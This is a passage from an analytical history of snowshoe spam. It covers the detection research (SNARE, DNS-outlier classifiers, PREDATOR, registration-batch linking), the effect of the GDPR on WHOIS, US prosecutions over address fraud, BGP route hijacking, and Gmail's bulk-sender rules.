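The last row matters most for snowshoe spam, because its senders keep moving to new addresses. SNARE would flag 5.2 percent of legitimate messages from unfamiliar addresses as spam, 26 times the rate for all senders. The other rows probably overstate SNARE's accuracy somewhat, because the researchers tested only messages that McAfee's system had classed as certain spam or certainly legitimate.

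SNARE's designers also had botnets in mind. They expected the timing of spam to reflect when people switch their computers on and off, and they expected infected machines not to accept connections on the mail ports. Rented servers run all night and can have those ports open. The density of nearby senders should still expose a spammer who fills a /24, but it reveals much less about one who has a single address in each of many /24s.

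### The cost to innocent neighbours

kd6lvw (2009), in *SNARE spam detection*, a post to the mailing list of the mail-filtering program MIMEDefang, objected that an honest sender might share a host with spammers and that SNARE would wrongly flag it. The poster also called the port test "way wrong", because many servers have firewalls that close every port they don't need. The figures from Hao and colleagues bear this out in part. None of the four ports was open on 90 percent of the spamming machines, but the same was true of 55 percent of the legitimate ones. The test is useful only in combination with other features.

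SNARE's false positives were also concentrated, with 30 to 40 percent of them on any given day coming from ten networks. The error rate can therefore be high for customers of particular providers even when the average is low.

The harm from listing a whole block depends on how much of it the spammer holds. Blocking the seller's nine /24s harms nobody else, because one customer rents all 2,304 addresses in them. If those addresses were instead spread across 2,304 /24s, one in each, 99.6 percent of the blocked addresses would belong to other people or to nobody.

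Hosting companies also complained. Jeffrey Lyon of Black Lotus (2011) told Spamhaus on a mailing list for network operators that he had just blocked two of his customers' ranges, one of 4 addresses and one of 32, to clear three SBL listings. He said he had done so without due process or any evidence from Spamhaus. This is only his side, and the listings may well have been correct, but it shows that a host could feel compelled to cut off customers before it was satisfied that they had done anything wrong.

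Sinha and colleagues report that list makers often reply that they only publish information and that network administrators do the blocking. This is accurate, but administrators have little choice because they can only accept or reject a list as a whole. The separate code for CSS entries gave them slightly more control, though it gave none to innocent senders, who have no contract with either the list maker or the receiver.

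A better defence is that listing a range puts pressure on the host. Spamhaus says in its slides that the SBL includes "escalations if needed", which in blocklist practice means widening a listing when a provider fails to act. A host can ignore one spammer's refused mail more easily than complaints from its other customers. However, those customers have done nothing wrong, and the contracts that hosts ended in late 2009 suggest that some hosts acted in response to narrower listings.

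Sinha and colleagues proposed that each receiver should decide for itself which neighbourhoods it could afford to block. Their program blocked a whole range only if it met three conditions:

1. The range's ordinary mail to the receiver was small compared with its spamtrap hits.
2. Known spamming addresses made up a large enough share of the range's active senders.
3. They also made up a minimum share of all the addresses in the range, so that one or two bad senders could not condemn a large, quiet block.

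If 50 of the 75 active senders in a /24 were already on the list, the program could treat the other 25 as likely spammers too. If the receiver's users got a lot of ordinary mail from that range, the first condition would keep the whole range from being blocked.

At its best setting, an ordinary spamtrap list blocked 0.67 percent of the department's legitimate mail and missed 71 percent of the spam. Although the new method treated whole ranges of addresses as spam sources, it blocked only 0.40 percent of legitimate mail, and it missed 48 percent of the spam. The difference in legitimate mail is less certain than the difference in spam, because the researchers identified spam mainly with SpamAssassin, a content filter that itself missed about 5 percent of spam. They checked some of the doubtful messages by hand.

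The researchers accepted that some people would object to blocking machines that had not yet sent any spam. Their method also requires either that list makers share raw spamtrap data with subscribers or that subscribers report their mail traffic to the list makers. Raw trap data could help a spammer find the traps and remove them from his mailing list.

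## 2013 to 2018: domains and DNS records reveal the common operator

Snowshoe spam grew from 7 percent of all spam in November 2013 to 15 percent in April 2014, according to research by Cisco, a maker of network equipment and mail filters, reported in *Snowshoe Spam–a New Type of Junk Email–Starting to Clog Inboxes* (Kerner, 2014). Total spam was rising too. The shutdown of two large botnets, Rustock in 2011 and Grum in 2012, had reduced it, but Cisco found that it had climbed back to its highest level since late 2010. Snowshoe spam's share therefore did not grow merely because botnets were sending less, as may have happened in late 2008.

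Cisco's figures can't be compared with Spamhaus's estimate from early 2009, which was a share of connections, not of spam. Other filtering companies, which like Cisco sold protection against snowshoe spam, also saw an increase, but Symantec told Kerner that it had no definitive figures.

Jaeson Schultz, a threat researcher at Cisco, attributed the growth to changes in how honest senders worked. They had cleaned up their mailing lists and settled on stable, well-known addresses, which made spam from anywhere else easier to spot. Spammers, he said, then scattered their mail to keep it reaching inboxes. McAfee noticed that snowshoe messages had begun to advertise drugs and Russian brides, which botnets had usually promoted.

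Counting spamtrap hits by /24 does not connect addresses in different ranges, so investigators examined the domains those addresses served and who had registered the domains.

### From one complaint to 80 domains

In May 2014 Cisco traced one operation step by step, starting from a French advert for half-price fashion and home decoration:

1. The advert reached a spamtrap of SpamCop, Cisco's blocklist, on the morning of 20 May. It came from the address 5.135.21.191, and the spamtrap hit was the only complaint against that address.
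2. Many other addresses in the same /24 also had a single recent complaint each.
3. Those addresses all belonged to machines with names under one domain, dim425.com.
4. WHOIS, the public register of domain owners, gave the owner as a company called RAYPROMAILING. A search for the same contact e-mail address found six domains, including dim424.com and dim426.com.
5. A search for the registrant's personal name found 80 domains.
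6. An archive of past DNS answers showed that many of the company's domains had a full /24 of mail servers each.

Neighbouring addresses would have exposed the first /24, and CSS had already listed 5.135.21.191. The domain records also revealed the company's other ranges, wherever they were, and some domains so new that they had not yet sent any mail. Even if only ten of the 80 domains had a full /24 each, a single message to a spamtrap would have led Cisco to 2,560 addresses.

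This kind of search works even when the registrant's name is false, as long as the spammer reuses it. It can also connect unrelated domains, since two people may share a name, and Cisco claimed only that the 80 domains potentially belonged to one person. Cisco had no mail from the newest domains to judge, but distrusted them because of the company's record and because some of the domain names contained words such as "promo" and "offres".

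Cisco had picked a simple example, since this company numbered its domains in sequence. Schultz told Kerner that snowshoe senders still tended to keep changing companies and domains, as in 2009. He said they also registered names under several top-level domains (the last part of a name, such as .com) so that their domains would not cluster. His team therefore compared registrants, domains and addresses, so that a spammer who invented a new company but kept an old address range could still be linked to his earlier mail.

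### Authentication makes the sending addresses public

A spammer who hides his name still has to publish the IP addresses he sends from if he wants his mail to pass SPF. The SPF record is public, so anyone can see that the addresses in it belong together.

The operator can shorten each DNS record by using more domains, but he has to buy them. The table divides the 2,304 addresses in the package that a seller advertised in early 2009.

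| Addresses per domain | Domains needed | What an observer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 9 | Very large DNS records |
| 16 | 144 | Fairly large records and many registrations |
| 2 | 1,152 | Ordinary records but over a thousand registrations |

The size of an SPF record only roughly indicates the number of senders, because a domain can authorise a whole range of IP addresses in one short entry or refer to another domain's record. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers published one detector for oversized DNS records and another for bulk domain registrations.

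### A daily search for oversized DNS records

*Melting the Snow* (van der Toorn, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, 2018) described a way to find snowshoe domains without seeing any mail. Earlier detectors had mostly used passive DNS, which records the lookups that people and mail servers make. A new domain appears there only when someone looks it up, and by then the spam may already have gone out. The researchers instead used OpenINTEL, a platform that has queried domains every day since February 2015, whether or not anyone is using them. It covered about 60 percent of all registered names.

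They kept only domains with an unusually large number of DNS records of some type, or with unusually long text records, which hold SPF entries. They tried four cut-offs, from the 97th to the 99.9th percentile. The lowest left about 57,000 domains a day to examine and the highest about 2,700. They went no lower because each day's analysis had to finish in time.

A machine-learning classifier then evaluated each outlier using 35 numerical features. Most were counts, such as how many IP addresses, mail servers, name servers and countries a domain used, or how many addresses were in its SPF record. The most important feature was whether the name in the DNS answer matched the name in the query, followed by the numbers of IPv4 addresses and mail servers.

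The researchers trained the classifier on equal numbers of spam domains and ordinary ones. They treated an outlier as spam if its name or one of its addresses was on any of four public blocklists, two of them from Spamhaus. The ordinary domains came from the Alexa list of the million most popular websites. The training data covered 18 to 24 April 2017, and the researchers tested the candidates on data from the following day.

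They chose among the classifiers by precision, the share of flagged domains that really were on a blocklist:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

The winner was a naive Bayes model, which learns how the features differ between spam and ordinary domains and combines them as if they were independent. It flagged 6,688 listed domains and 110 unlisted ones, so its precision was 6,688 / 6,798, or 98.38 percent. The table compares it with the model that had the highest overall accuracy.

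| Classifier | Listed domains it found | Unlisted domains it flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen model | 6,688 of 14,530 (46%) | 110 of 10,851 (1%) | 98.4% |
| Most accurate model | 13,330 of 14,530 (92%) | 2,075 of 10,851 (19%) | 86.5% |

The researchers accepted missing more than half the listed domains because they considered losing a legitimate message much worse than delivering a spam message.

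In its comparison of classifiers, the paper reports that 14,530 of the 25,381 test domains (57 percent) were on a blocklist, but in a summary of the same test data it gives 24,968 (98 percent). If the first count is right, the domains that the classifier flagged were on a blocklist far more often than random picks from the outliers would have been, but if the second is right, random picks would have done just as well.

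### What the search found in the summer of 2017

From 24 May to 5 September 2017 the classifier flagged 35,004 domains. The researchers checked when each one appeared on an existing blocklist.

| When a blocklist listed the domain | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the classifier flagged it, or less than two days after | 30,705 | 87.72% |
| 2 to 104 days after | 1,972 | 5.63% |
| Not during the study | 2,327 | 6.65% |

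Of the flagged domains, 93.35 percent appeared on a blocklist at some point. The training labels came from the same blocklists, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. A model trained on those lists should match them even where they are wrong. It will also tend to find spammers whose DNS records resemble those of spammers already listed, and may miss those who work differently. The pharmacy spammer of December 2018, whose SPF record named only two addresses, would probably not have been among the outliers.

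The classifier flagged 1,154 domains at least a week before they appeared on a blocklist, including 949 at least 60 days before. The longest lead was 104 days, which is the time between the study's first and last days, so the study could not have found a longer one. Only 22 domains had leads of between one and two months. This uneven pattern may mean that many of the 949 domains belonged to a few operators. If so, the number of domains overstates how many separate operations the classifier caught early.

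The 2,327 domains that no blocklist added could have been false alarms or spam domains that the lists had missed. Checking more blocklists could not show which, so the researchers looked for the domains in real mail.

### The trial on Dutch university mail

SURFnet, the Dutch research and education network, filtered mail for most of its connected universities and colleges. Its filter gave each message a score, marked it as spam at 5 points and discarded it above 10. For the trial, SURFnet added the researchers' list to the filter but gave each match only 0.1 points, so that mistakes in the list would hardly affect anyone's mail.

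Only 130 of the flagged domains appeared in messages. Of these, 69 were not blocklisted during the trial, but 38 of those 69 had an average spam score above 5. Other parts of the filter had therefore also rated their messages as suspicious, so the 69 were probably not mostly false alarms.

The filter processed 3,773 messages that contained a flagged domain. In 1,695 of them, the domain was not yet on any blocklist or was never added to one. The filter had already marked 560 of these as spam, but the other 1,135 had scored below 5 and passed. Adding one point for a flagged domain would have marked 19.1 percent of the 1,135 as spam, and adding two points would have marked 52.3 percent, about 594 messages.

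Nobody read the 1,135 messages to check that they were spam. To protect users' privacy, SURFnet withheld the text and only occasionally showed the researchers a subject line. The best evidence that the messages were spam is that all but 77 contained a domain that had also appeared in mail scoring above 5. The researchers advised filter operators to treat their list as circumstantial evidence.

About 594 messages in three months is only six or seven a day across many universities. SURFnet still thought the list worthwhile, because its existing filter had been letting these messages through, and decided to use it permanently with a score of 2 points. At that score, a match blocks a message only if other features have already earned the message at least 3 points.

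### Hailstorm spam

Blocklists take some time to add a new source after its first message. Spammers exploit that delay with hailstorm spam, sending a whole campaign from many addresses in one short burst.

Schultz and Williams described an early example from 15 August 2014, in which messages with the misspelt subject "inovice" carried a PDF file that attacked Adobe Reader. The campaign lasted about three hours, but at one point it made up almost 10 percent of the spam that Cisco saw. Most messages came from different addresses, many of which had never sent mail before. They called it snowshoe spam, but thought the senders were probably hijacked machines, which would make it botnet spam by Spamhaus's definition. The messages were easy to connect because they all carried the same file.

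Sophos' *Snowshoe Spam is on the Rise*, also from 2014, described addresses that spammers used only once, to send a short, very large burst of mail. The company proposed examining mail more closely if it came from senders with little or no reputation. This would remove the advantage that unknown senders had over those with a bad record, but honest new senders would also face more checks.

Around 2016, Dohrmann, Rodriguez and Schultz of Cisco compared DNS traffic for snowshoe and hailstorm spam. Receiving servers look up a sender's domain, so the number of queries is a rough measure of how much mail mentions it. Their example of a snowshoe domain never drew more than 35 queries an hour. Their example of a hailstorm domain drew almost none, then more than 75,000 in an hour, then almost none again.

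A hailstorm spammer expects the domain to be blocklisted and tries to finish sending first, whereas a snowshoe spammer tries to delay the listing. If a blocklist takes ten minutes to add a new domain, servers making 75,000 queries an hour would look up the hailstorm domain 12,500 times before it was listed. At 35 queries an hour, they would look up the snowshoe domain about six times in those ten minutes, and 12,500 lookups would take 15 days.

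A burst is much easier to notice than slow sending, but only once the mail is arriving. Even a large burst reaches only a small part of the internet's mail servers. In a sample of 475 hailstorm domains, which averaged 9,332 queries in their busiest hour, the spam reached 2.6 percent of mail servers in the United States and 0.8 percent elsewhere. Listing a domain quickly could still help the other servers if the spammer used it again.

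Dohrmann and colleagues therefore tried to predict which domains a spammer would use next. An advert for a slimming product led through a chain of websites whose owners used privacy services to hide their details. Only the domain in the From line, coisow.us, had a visible contact address, which also appeared on hundreds of other domains in similar campaigns. Blocking those domains in advance removes the spammer's advantage of speed, but the researchers did not report how often their predictions were right.

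They attributed the visible address to laziness. But the coisow.us address may have been visible for another reason. A 2005 US government decision requires the details of .us owners to stay public, as Lu, Liu and colleagues note in *From WHOIS to WHOWAS*. Laziness is more plausible in the researchers' second example, a .com domain whose contact address also led to other hailstorm domains.

Faster blocking also makes spam more expensive. Spamhaus pointed out in 2019 that a domain may cost only a few dollars, but the total grows quickly if a spammer needs thousands and each is useful for only a few minutes. By then, Spamhaus was trying to cut seconds rather than minutes from its own delay. It also recommended blocking by domain because a spammer has to register a domain before using it, which gives defenders time to act before the first message.

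### Judging a domain on the day of its registration

In *Understanding the Domain Registration Behavior of Spammers*, Hao, Thomas and colleagues (2013) argued that detectors relying on links in spam or on DNS lookups worked only after a campaign had begun. Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues (2016) then presented a detector in *PREDATOR* that used only what was known when someone registered a domain.

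They reasoned that criminals need many domains, both to make money and to replace those that end up on blocklists. Princeton University's *New tool detects malicious websites before they cause harm* (2016) adds that buying in bulk gets them a discount. A criminal may therefore register hundreds of domains at once, with random-looking names or slight variations on one name, such as "home" and "homes". PREDATOR scored each new domain on 22 features, including how many other domains the same registrar (a company that sells domains) had registered within the same five minutes and how similar their names were.

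The researchers tested PREDATOR on 12.8 million .com and .net registrations made over five months, according to TheDomains' *2 Universities Develop PREDATOR To Find Malicious Domains As Early As Registration* (2016). It detected 70 percent of the domains that later appeared on blocklists, typically days or weeks before the lists did, and wrongly flagged 0.35 percent of legitimate domains.

At that error rate, the share of PREDATOR's warnings that are correct depends on how many new domains are malicious. People were registering about 80,000 domains a day. If 10 percent were malicious, PREDATOR would correctly flag 5,600 a day and wrongly flag 252, so 96 percent of its warnings would be correct. If only 1 percent were malicious, it would correctly flag 560 and wrongly flag 277, so 67 percent would be correct.

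Nick Feamster, one of the designers, suggested that registrars could respond to a warning by delaying the sale and investigating the buyer. This would limit the harm from a false alarm, but it would rely on registrars to delay their own sales. Blocklists, which don't sell domains, could also use the scores.

Princeton University called this a more permanent form of protection because it could stop criminals from buying domains. That seems too optimistic, since buyers choose when and where to register their domains. Schultz had said in 2014 that snowshoe spammers already avoided clustering their domains under one registrar. But buying domains separately takes more work, and many spammers evidently kept buying them in batches.

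### Linking domains after the names disappeared

The search that took Cisco from one domain to 80 became much harder in 2018. WHOIS had published the names and addresses of private people, which the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, protected from 25 May. A week before that date, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, issued temporary rules that required registrars to hide the personal details covered by the law and allowed them to hide everyone else's.

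Lu and colleagues examined 1.2 billion WHOIS records from 2018 and 2019. Of 143 large registrars and registries (the organisations that run top-level domains), 124 hid the personal details of European owners, and at least 80 of those also hid other owners' details. A large registrar told the researchers it was easier to treat all customers alike, especially with one week to prepare.

*WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study* (Aaron, Chapin and colleagues, 2021) measured the result in a sample of 3,000 domains. Before the change, WHOIS did not identify the owners of 24.3 percent of domains, because they used privacy services. By late 2020, it did not identify the owners of 86.5 percent. The study argues that registrars hid about five times as much as the law required, since the GDPR protects people but not companies. That estimate assumes companies own half of all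 domains. The study's sponsors included DomainTools, which sells the kind of registrant search that Cisco had used, although the study states that sponsors did not influence the findings.

Public registration details also exposed owners to spammers and marketing firms, who collected their addresses from WHOIS. Owners had used privacy services partly to prevent this.

Some criminals hid their details even before the law required it. Aaron and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which 31.2 percent of domains registered for phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords) used a privacy service. About two thirds still showed a name, whether true or false. In their own sample of 1,000 phishing domains from 2020, only 7 percent had visible contact details. Comparable figures for snowshoe domains don't seem to exist, but the change must have removed many leads for spam investigators too.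 Lu and colleagues found that 35 of 51 security papers that used WHOIS data had relied on details now hidden.

A small change in how registrars mask contact addresses can break the link between an operator's domains. The contact address that led Cisco to six domains ended in o-w-o.info, which OVH, a hosting company, used for masked addresses in Lu and colleagues' examples. The alias apparently hid the owner's real address in 2014 but still connected his domains, because all six used the same alias. By the time of the later study, OVH was among the registrars that gave every domain a different alias, so the same search would find only one domain.

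Registration times remained public, and in December 2018 Spamhaus used them to link domains without needing a registrant's name. It looked up the names of the addresses around the one that had sent the "Breaking News" pharmacy adverts and found 28 in a row, from 162.244.13.35 to 162.244.13.62, divided evenly among 14 domains. The spammer had registered all 14 through Namecheap, the four .info domains within 11 seconds on 8 November and the ten .com domains within 63 seconds on 19 November.

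Timing alone would be weak evidence, because at 80,000 registrations a day, people worldwide register about 58 domains in any 63 seconds. Ten unrelated buyers are much less likely to use the same registrar in that minute and then end up on consecutive addresses. The order of the addresses also suggests a common operator, though Spamhaus did not mention it. Going up through the range, the ten .com domains appear in exactly the reverse order of their registration. For ten unrelated domains, the chance of that order is 1 in 3,628,800 (10!). The spammer, or his software, probably worked through a list sorted newest first.

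Only five of the 14 domains were sending spam when Spamhaus caught the message. Spamhaus concluded that it could safely block the other nine before they sent anything, and the spammer later used them.

In 2025, ICANN researchers Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues tested this kind of linking on a much larger scale. In *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches*, they grouped 16.6 million domains registered in the first three months of that year. Domains in a batch had the same registrar and name servers, and each was registered within five seconds of another in the batch. This is stricter than PREDATOR's five-minute window, which could mix in other customers of the same registrar. The researchers kept only batches of 10 to 1,000 domains whose names shared a pattern. One registrar checked a sample against its customer accounts and found that every batch of at least ten domains belonged to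 a single account holder.

These filtered batches contained 16 percent of all new domains but 45.7 percent of those on spam blocklists. But only about 24 percent of the domains in the batches were blocklisted. Companies also buy domains in bulk, for example to protect a brand, so a batch shows common ownership but not bad intent. At least one domain in a batch must still have a bad record, such as a spamtrap hit, before a filter has reason to treat the rest as suspicious.

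Cheadle and colleagues acknowledge that a buyer could escape their method by spreading purchases over time or across several registrars, though this would take more money and effort. Criminals seem to take more care with the domains they most want to keep. Only 14.3 percent of the domains used to control botnets fell into filtered batches, less than a third of the share for spam domains, which their owners expect to throw away.

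## 2014 to 2023: where the address ranges came from, and the prosecutions

A spammer who loses a domain to a blocklist can register another within seconds. IP addresses were harder to replace because free IPv4 addresses were running out. The regional registries, which assign address ranges to companies, drew on a global pool that ran out in 2011. ARIN, the registry for the United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean, used up its own free supply in 2015, according to an appeals court opinion reprinted in the Federal Public Defender's Office's *Appendix to Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025). IPv6 addresses were still plentiful, but existing networks had been built for IPv4.

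After that, a spammer who wanted a new range usually had to get it from an existing holder. He could lease or buy one, take over one that its holder had stopped using, or announce someone else's range to the internet's routers.

### Leasing and buying

According to the IRS's *Spammers plead guilty, company forfeits $4.9 million* (2022), a block of about 65,500 addresses was worth about $650,000 ($10 an address) between 2010 and 2014, and as much as $3.3 million ($50 an address) by 2022. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2022) put the market price that same month at only $15 to $25 an address. Even $50 is less than two months' rent at the $31 a month that one seller charged for each address in 2009. His customers must have been paying mainly for bandwidth and for a host that accepted spam, so higher address prices alone would not have priced them out.

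Leasing suits a snowshoe spammer better than buying because he can return a range once it is blocklisted and leave the owner to repair its reputation. A lease also puts another company between him and the registry's records, as resellers did in 2009.

Leasing is now common. *WHEREIS* (2026), a study of whether address ranges are where their registrations place them, cites an estimate by Du and colleagues that owners lease out 4.1 percent of all IPv4 space, more than 150 million addresses. Many tenants are presumably honest companies that can no longer get addresses from a registry.

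The study also checked whether leasing explained the mismatches. Of the ranges it rated fully inconsistent with their registered location, Du and colleagues' list of leased ranges included 27.3 percent of those under ARIN, 12.5 percent of those under AFRINIC, the African registry, and none of those under the other three registries. Finding a range far from its registered location is therefore only weak evidence that it is leased, and a lease is not evidence of spam.

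### Three American prosecutions

| | Michael Persaud | Adconion employees | Amir Golestan and Micfo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | Ten counts of wire fraud | Ten counts, including conspiracy, wire fraud and e-mail fraud | 20 counts of wire fraud |
| Addresses | No total given; at least nine networks | More than 500,000 | About 1.3 million |
| Plea | Not guilty, February 2017 | Three pleaded guilty to misdemeanours, June 2022 | Guilty on all counts, November 2021 |
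| Penalty | Up to 20 years a count if convicted | Plea terms: 100 hours of community service and a fine of up to $100,000 each | Golestan: five years in prison; Micfo: 30 days' probation |
| Snowshoe spam | Alleged by name | Inferred; the charges concern spam from hijacked addresses | Not charged; press reports of resale to spammers |

Prosecutors used the term "snowshoe spamming" in only one of the three cases, Persaud's. According to *Alleged Cyber Spammer Indicted on Federal Fraud Charges*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, he used the technique to send well over a million messages. Sophos places the alleged activity between 2012 and 2015.

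The indictment accused Persaud of fraud for getting access to the networks by falsely promising not to send spam, rather than for spreading the mail across them. The hosts' rules against spam had not kept him out, but they gave prosecutors a basis for the fraud charge. When a network ended his lease, he allegedly went to another under a name such as "Michael Prescott" or "Jeff Martinez", in some instances with a false driver's licence and debit card. He denied the charges at his arraignment.

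Employees of Adconion, an online advertising company, took over address ranges that belonged to eleven other organisations. Prosecutors said the employees looked for registered but inactive ranges, created e-mail accounts under the registrants' domain names, and used those accounts to send hosting companies forged letters of authorisation. Such a letter gives a holder's permission for someone else to use its addresses. A host that checked only whether the letter came from the registrant's domain would have found nothing wrong.

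Adconion sent over 10 billion messages from these addresses between December 2010 and September 2014, an average of about 20,000 per address. Each address in the package advertised in 2009 was supposed to be able to send more than that in a day. Adconion's addresses either sent very little at a time or did not stay useful for long. Both patterns would fit snowshoe spamming, as would the made-up business names and virtual offices that employees used to hide the company's connection to the mail.

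The three employees who pleaded guilty in June 2022 were originally charged with felonies but pleaded to misdemeanours, with sentencing due that October. A fourth accepted a deferred prosecution that included a $50,000 payment to a fund for crime victims. The company had already agreed to forfeit $4.9 million. The U.S. attorney, Randy Grossman, said the case was the first in the country to charge anyone under the CAN-SPAM Act's ban on spamming from hijacked IP addresses. The indictment came in October 2018, nearly 15 years after the Act took effect.

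KrebsOnSecurity found in a court filing that Adconion had also leased more than 65,000 addresses from a Dutch company in 2013. A South African news outlet and an independent researcher later named that company as a main beneficiary of the taking of some four million addresses from AFRINIC. AFRINIC reportedly reclaimed the block Adconion had leased. A sender can thus end up with stolen addresses through a lease that looks ordinary.

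Golestan got his addresses directly from the registry, ARIN, which assigned them only to companies that could show a need for them. When his hosting company, Micfo, no longer qualified for more, he applied through invented companies with invented officers, which he called "Channel Partners". The appeal court put the total at about 1.3 million addresses, whereas KrebsOnSecurity's *Tech CEO Pleads to Wire Fraud in IP Address Scheme* (2021) reports that ARIN moved in 2018 to revoke 735,000.

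He made about $3.3 million by selling some of the addresses before ARIN noticed an attempted $6 million sale and blocked it. The district court ordered him to forfeit the profits and the address rights, and the appeals court upheld his conviction in August 2025.

The charges against Micfo's owner concerned how he obtained and resold the addresses, and the link to spam comes from the press. iTnews' *Cloud owner in court over fraud to obtain IP addresses* reported that spammers had bought several of the blocks and that Micfo was in Spamhaus's Register of Known Spam Operations. It is reasonable to guess that the buyers spread their mail thinly over the addresses, but prosecutors did not have to prove it.

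The district court held that the right to use and assign an IP address counts as property, rejecting Golestan's argument that addresses are not property and that he therefore could not have obtained them by fraud. Prosecutors can therefore charge a supplier of fraudulently obtained addresses without tracing any spam.

### Announcing someone else's addresses

Every network uses a protocol called BGP to announce to its neighbours which address ranges it can reach. The neighbours' routers largely accept these announcements without verifying them. A spammer whose provider does not check his announcements can announce an unused range without leasing it or forging a letter, send mail from it for a few hours, and then withdraw the announcement.

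In 2006 Ramachandran and Feamster reported spam from very large address ranges that appeared on the internet for less than a day. Only a few more cases were reported before Vervier, Thonnard and Dacier searched for them systematically in *Mind Your Blocks* (2015). They estimated that as much as 20 percent of IPv4 space had an owner but was not in public use, so another network could announce it without anyone noticing.

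The researchers' spamtraps received about 3.5 million messages a day from 24,000 address ranges. They could monitor about 8,000 ranges a day, and gave priority to any that had appeared on the internet in the previous 24 hours. For seven days, they recorded the routes to each monitored range from six collection points and traced the path that traffic to it took. They expected these to change suddenly when a spammer released a hijacked range.

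Between January 2013 and June 2014, the researchers monitored 391,444 address ranges and gave each a score from 0 to 1 for unusual routing. Only 437 scored above 0.75. The researchers examined these by hand and judged 373 of them, or 85 percent, to be harmless. Many were networks that had dropped off the internet for a while and come back. The other 64 had probably been hijacked.

The 64 ranges reached the internet through at most ten suspicious networks. The researchers searched routing archives for other ranges that had come through those networks in the same way and found 2,591, for a total of 2,655. Of these hijacks, 85.5 percent lasted less than a day. Most of the ranges were /24s, and most had never been announced before.

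The spam traps received nothing from the additional 2,591 ranges, so it is unclear how much of this hijacking was for spam. The researchers suggested that the hijackers might have used those ranges to host servers instead. But an internet provider that had unknowingly carried 770 of the short hijacks confirmed that a customer had announced ranges he did not own. The provider had received many spam complaints, and the customer turned out to be working with a spammer apparently based in Russia.

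Route hijacking was real and well hidden, but it was a minor source of spam. The 64 ranges that sent spam sent the traps only 4,964 messages in 18 months. At 3.5 million messages a day, the traps would have received about 1.9 billion in that time. The researchers could not monitor every range and probably missed some hijacks, but even if they had missed 99 percent of the spam from hijacked ranges, it would still have been less than 0.03 percent of the total.

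Short hijacks worked against blocklists. Of the 58 ranges that sent spam during hijacks of a week or less, Spamhaus had listed only seven by the time the hijack ended. Listing a range afterwards achieved little, because the hijackers almost never reused one.

The hijackers were much less careful to vary the rest of their infrastructure. One campaign moved through 12 hijacked ranges in about twelve weeks, but its domains came from one registrar and one privacy service, and the websites it advertised shared the same servers. The networks that announced the ranges were an even stronger clue, because a single network had taken part in 793 of the 2,655 hijacks. Its provider ended the contract after learning of this.

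### Refusing a range entirely

A mail blocklist blocks only the mail from a hijacked range. The 58 ranges in the short hijacks had also hosted the websites that the spam advertised, under 1,174 domain names. Networks can use Spamhaus's DROP (Don't Route Or Peer) list to refuse all traffic to and from such ranges. The list is a subset of the SBL, limited to ranges that professional spammers or other cybercriminals have hijacked or leased.

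Blocking a range that a criminal controls completely harms no innocent neighbours, but it can harm the owner of a hijacked range. Vervier and colleagues looked up the owners of 100 ranges from the short hijacks, and 59 seemed to be still in business. These owners could start using their addresses and find that other networks refuse them.

DROP also depends on how quickly Spamhaus finds a range. Of the 35 hijacked ranges whose hijacks lasted more than a week, two appeared on blocklists within two days. Another four took between two weeks and two months to appear, and two of those hijacks were already over by then.

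Networks can also check announcements using a system called RPKI. The holder of a range publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that don't match. In 2,454 of the 2,655 hijacks, the wrong network announced the range, which this check could have caught. In the other 201, the hijacker forged the right network's number and pretended to be its provider, so this check alone would not have helped. The check also requires a signed record, which an owner who has forgotten about a range is unlikely to have published.

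### Closing the mail port at the host

Large cloud companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, began blocking outgoing connections on port 25 by default for many customers. Home internet providers had done the same a decade or more earlier to stop botnets. Under the block, a newly rented machine cannot deliver mail directly to other companies' servers, even if its address has a spotless record. Customers who need to send mail must request an exception or use a mail service that can count their messages.

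The default makes hosts less dependent on customer identity checks, which spammers can defeat with a false driver's licence. But it applies only at hosts that adopt it, and a spammer who has his own address range can move that range to a host that hasn't.

### Higher costs or new suppliers

Adconion's forfeiture gives a rough idea of what a spammer could afford to pay for addresses. If the $4.9 million was all its revenue from the 10 billion messages, it earned about 49 cents per thousand. At that rate, a spammer would have covered the cost of the package advertised in 2009 even if Spamhaus had listed every range after ten days, but only about a quarter of it if Spamhaus had listed them after one day.

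Using forged letters also saved the company the expense of buying addresses. At $10 each, 500,000 addresses would have cost about $5 million, as much as the company forfeited, although it could have resold them later.

Spammers were stealing addresses before addresses became scarce. By 2008, when registries still had unassigned addresses to give out, a company called Media Breakaway had hijacked tens of thousands from a defunct firm. Stolen addresses had other attractions, such as a clean record and someone else's name in the register. Higher prices probably made theft more worthwhile later.

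An individual spammer who lost a supplier could often just find another. If the allegations against Persaud are true, he responded to each termination with a new name and sometimes a forged document, and still found at least nine networks. The courts were too slow to change that. Adconion's employees pleaded guilty nearly eight years after the scheme ended, having agreed to fines and community service. Kigerl found that prison, unlike fines, deterred spammers, but the only prison sentence in the three cases went to a man who sold addresses.

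Measures against suppliers with many ranges had more effect. When one provider dropped a customer, it removed the network behind 30 percent of the hijacks that Vervier and colleagues found, and when ARIN refused one transfer, it kept $6 million worth of addresses off the market. A spammer can replace a single /24 for the price of a short lease, but needs longer to find another network that will announce stolen ranges or another registry that will be fooled by invented companies. Closing port 25 also had a broad effect, but senders could still turn to the large mail services, whose servers other receivers can hardly block without losing too much legitimate mail.

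## 2022 to 2026: providers count by domain, and senders move inside the large mail services

A sender gains little by renting 2,000 IP addresses if the receiver counts mail by domain. Google has applied a rule of this kind since February 2024, and Microsoft followed in 2025. Some senders now use accounts at Google and Microsoft instead of renting addresses, because other receivers can't block those companies' servers without also blocking legitimate mail.

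### The bulk-sender rules

Google's *Email sender guidelines* set two levels of requirements for mail to personal Gmail accounts. Every sender, however small, must authenticate its mail with SPF or DKIM, have matching forward and reverse DNS names, encrypt the connection, and keep its spam rate (the share of messages that recipients report as spam) below 0.3 percent.

Anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day must use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record, and use a domain in the From line that matches one SPF or DKIM has verified. The DMARC policy can be "none", which asks receivers to take no action against mail that fails. Marketing mail also needs one-click unsubscribe. The sender puts a web address in the message's header, and clicking "unsubscribe" at the top of the message sends a request to that address, so the recipient doesn't have to find a link in the text or fill in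 a form.

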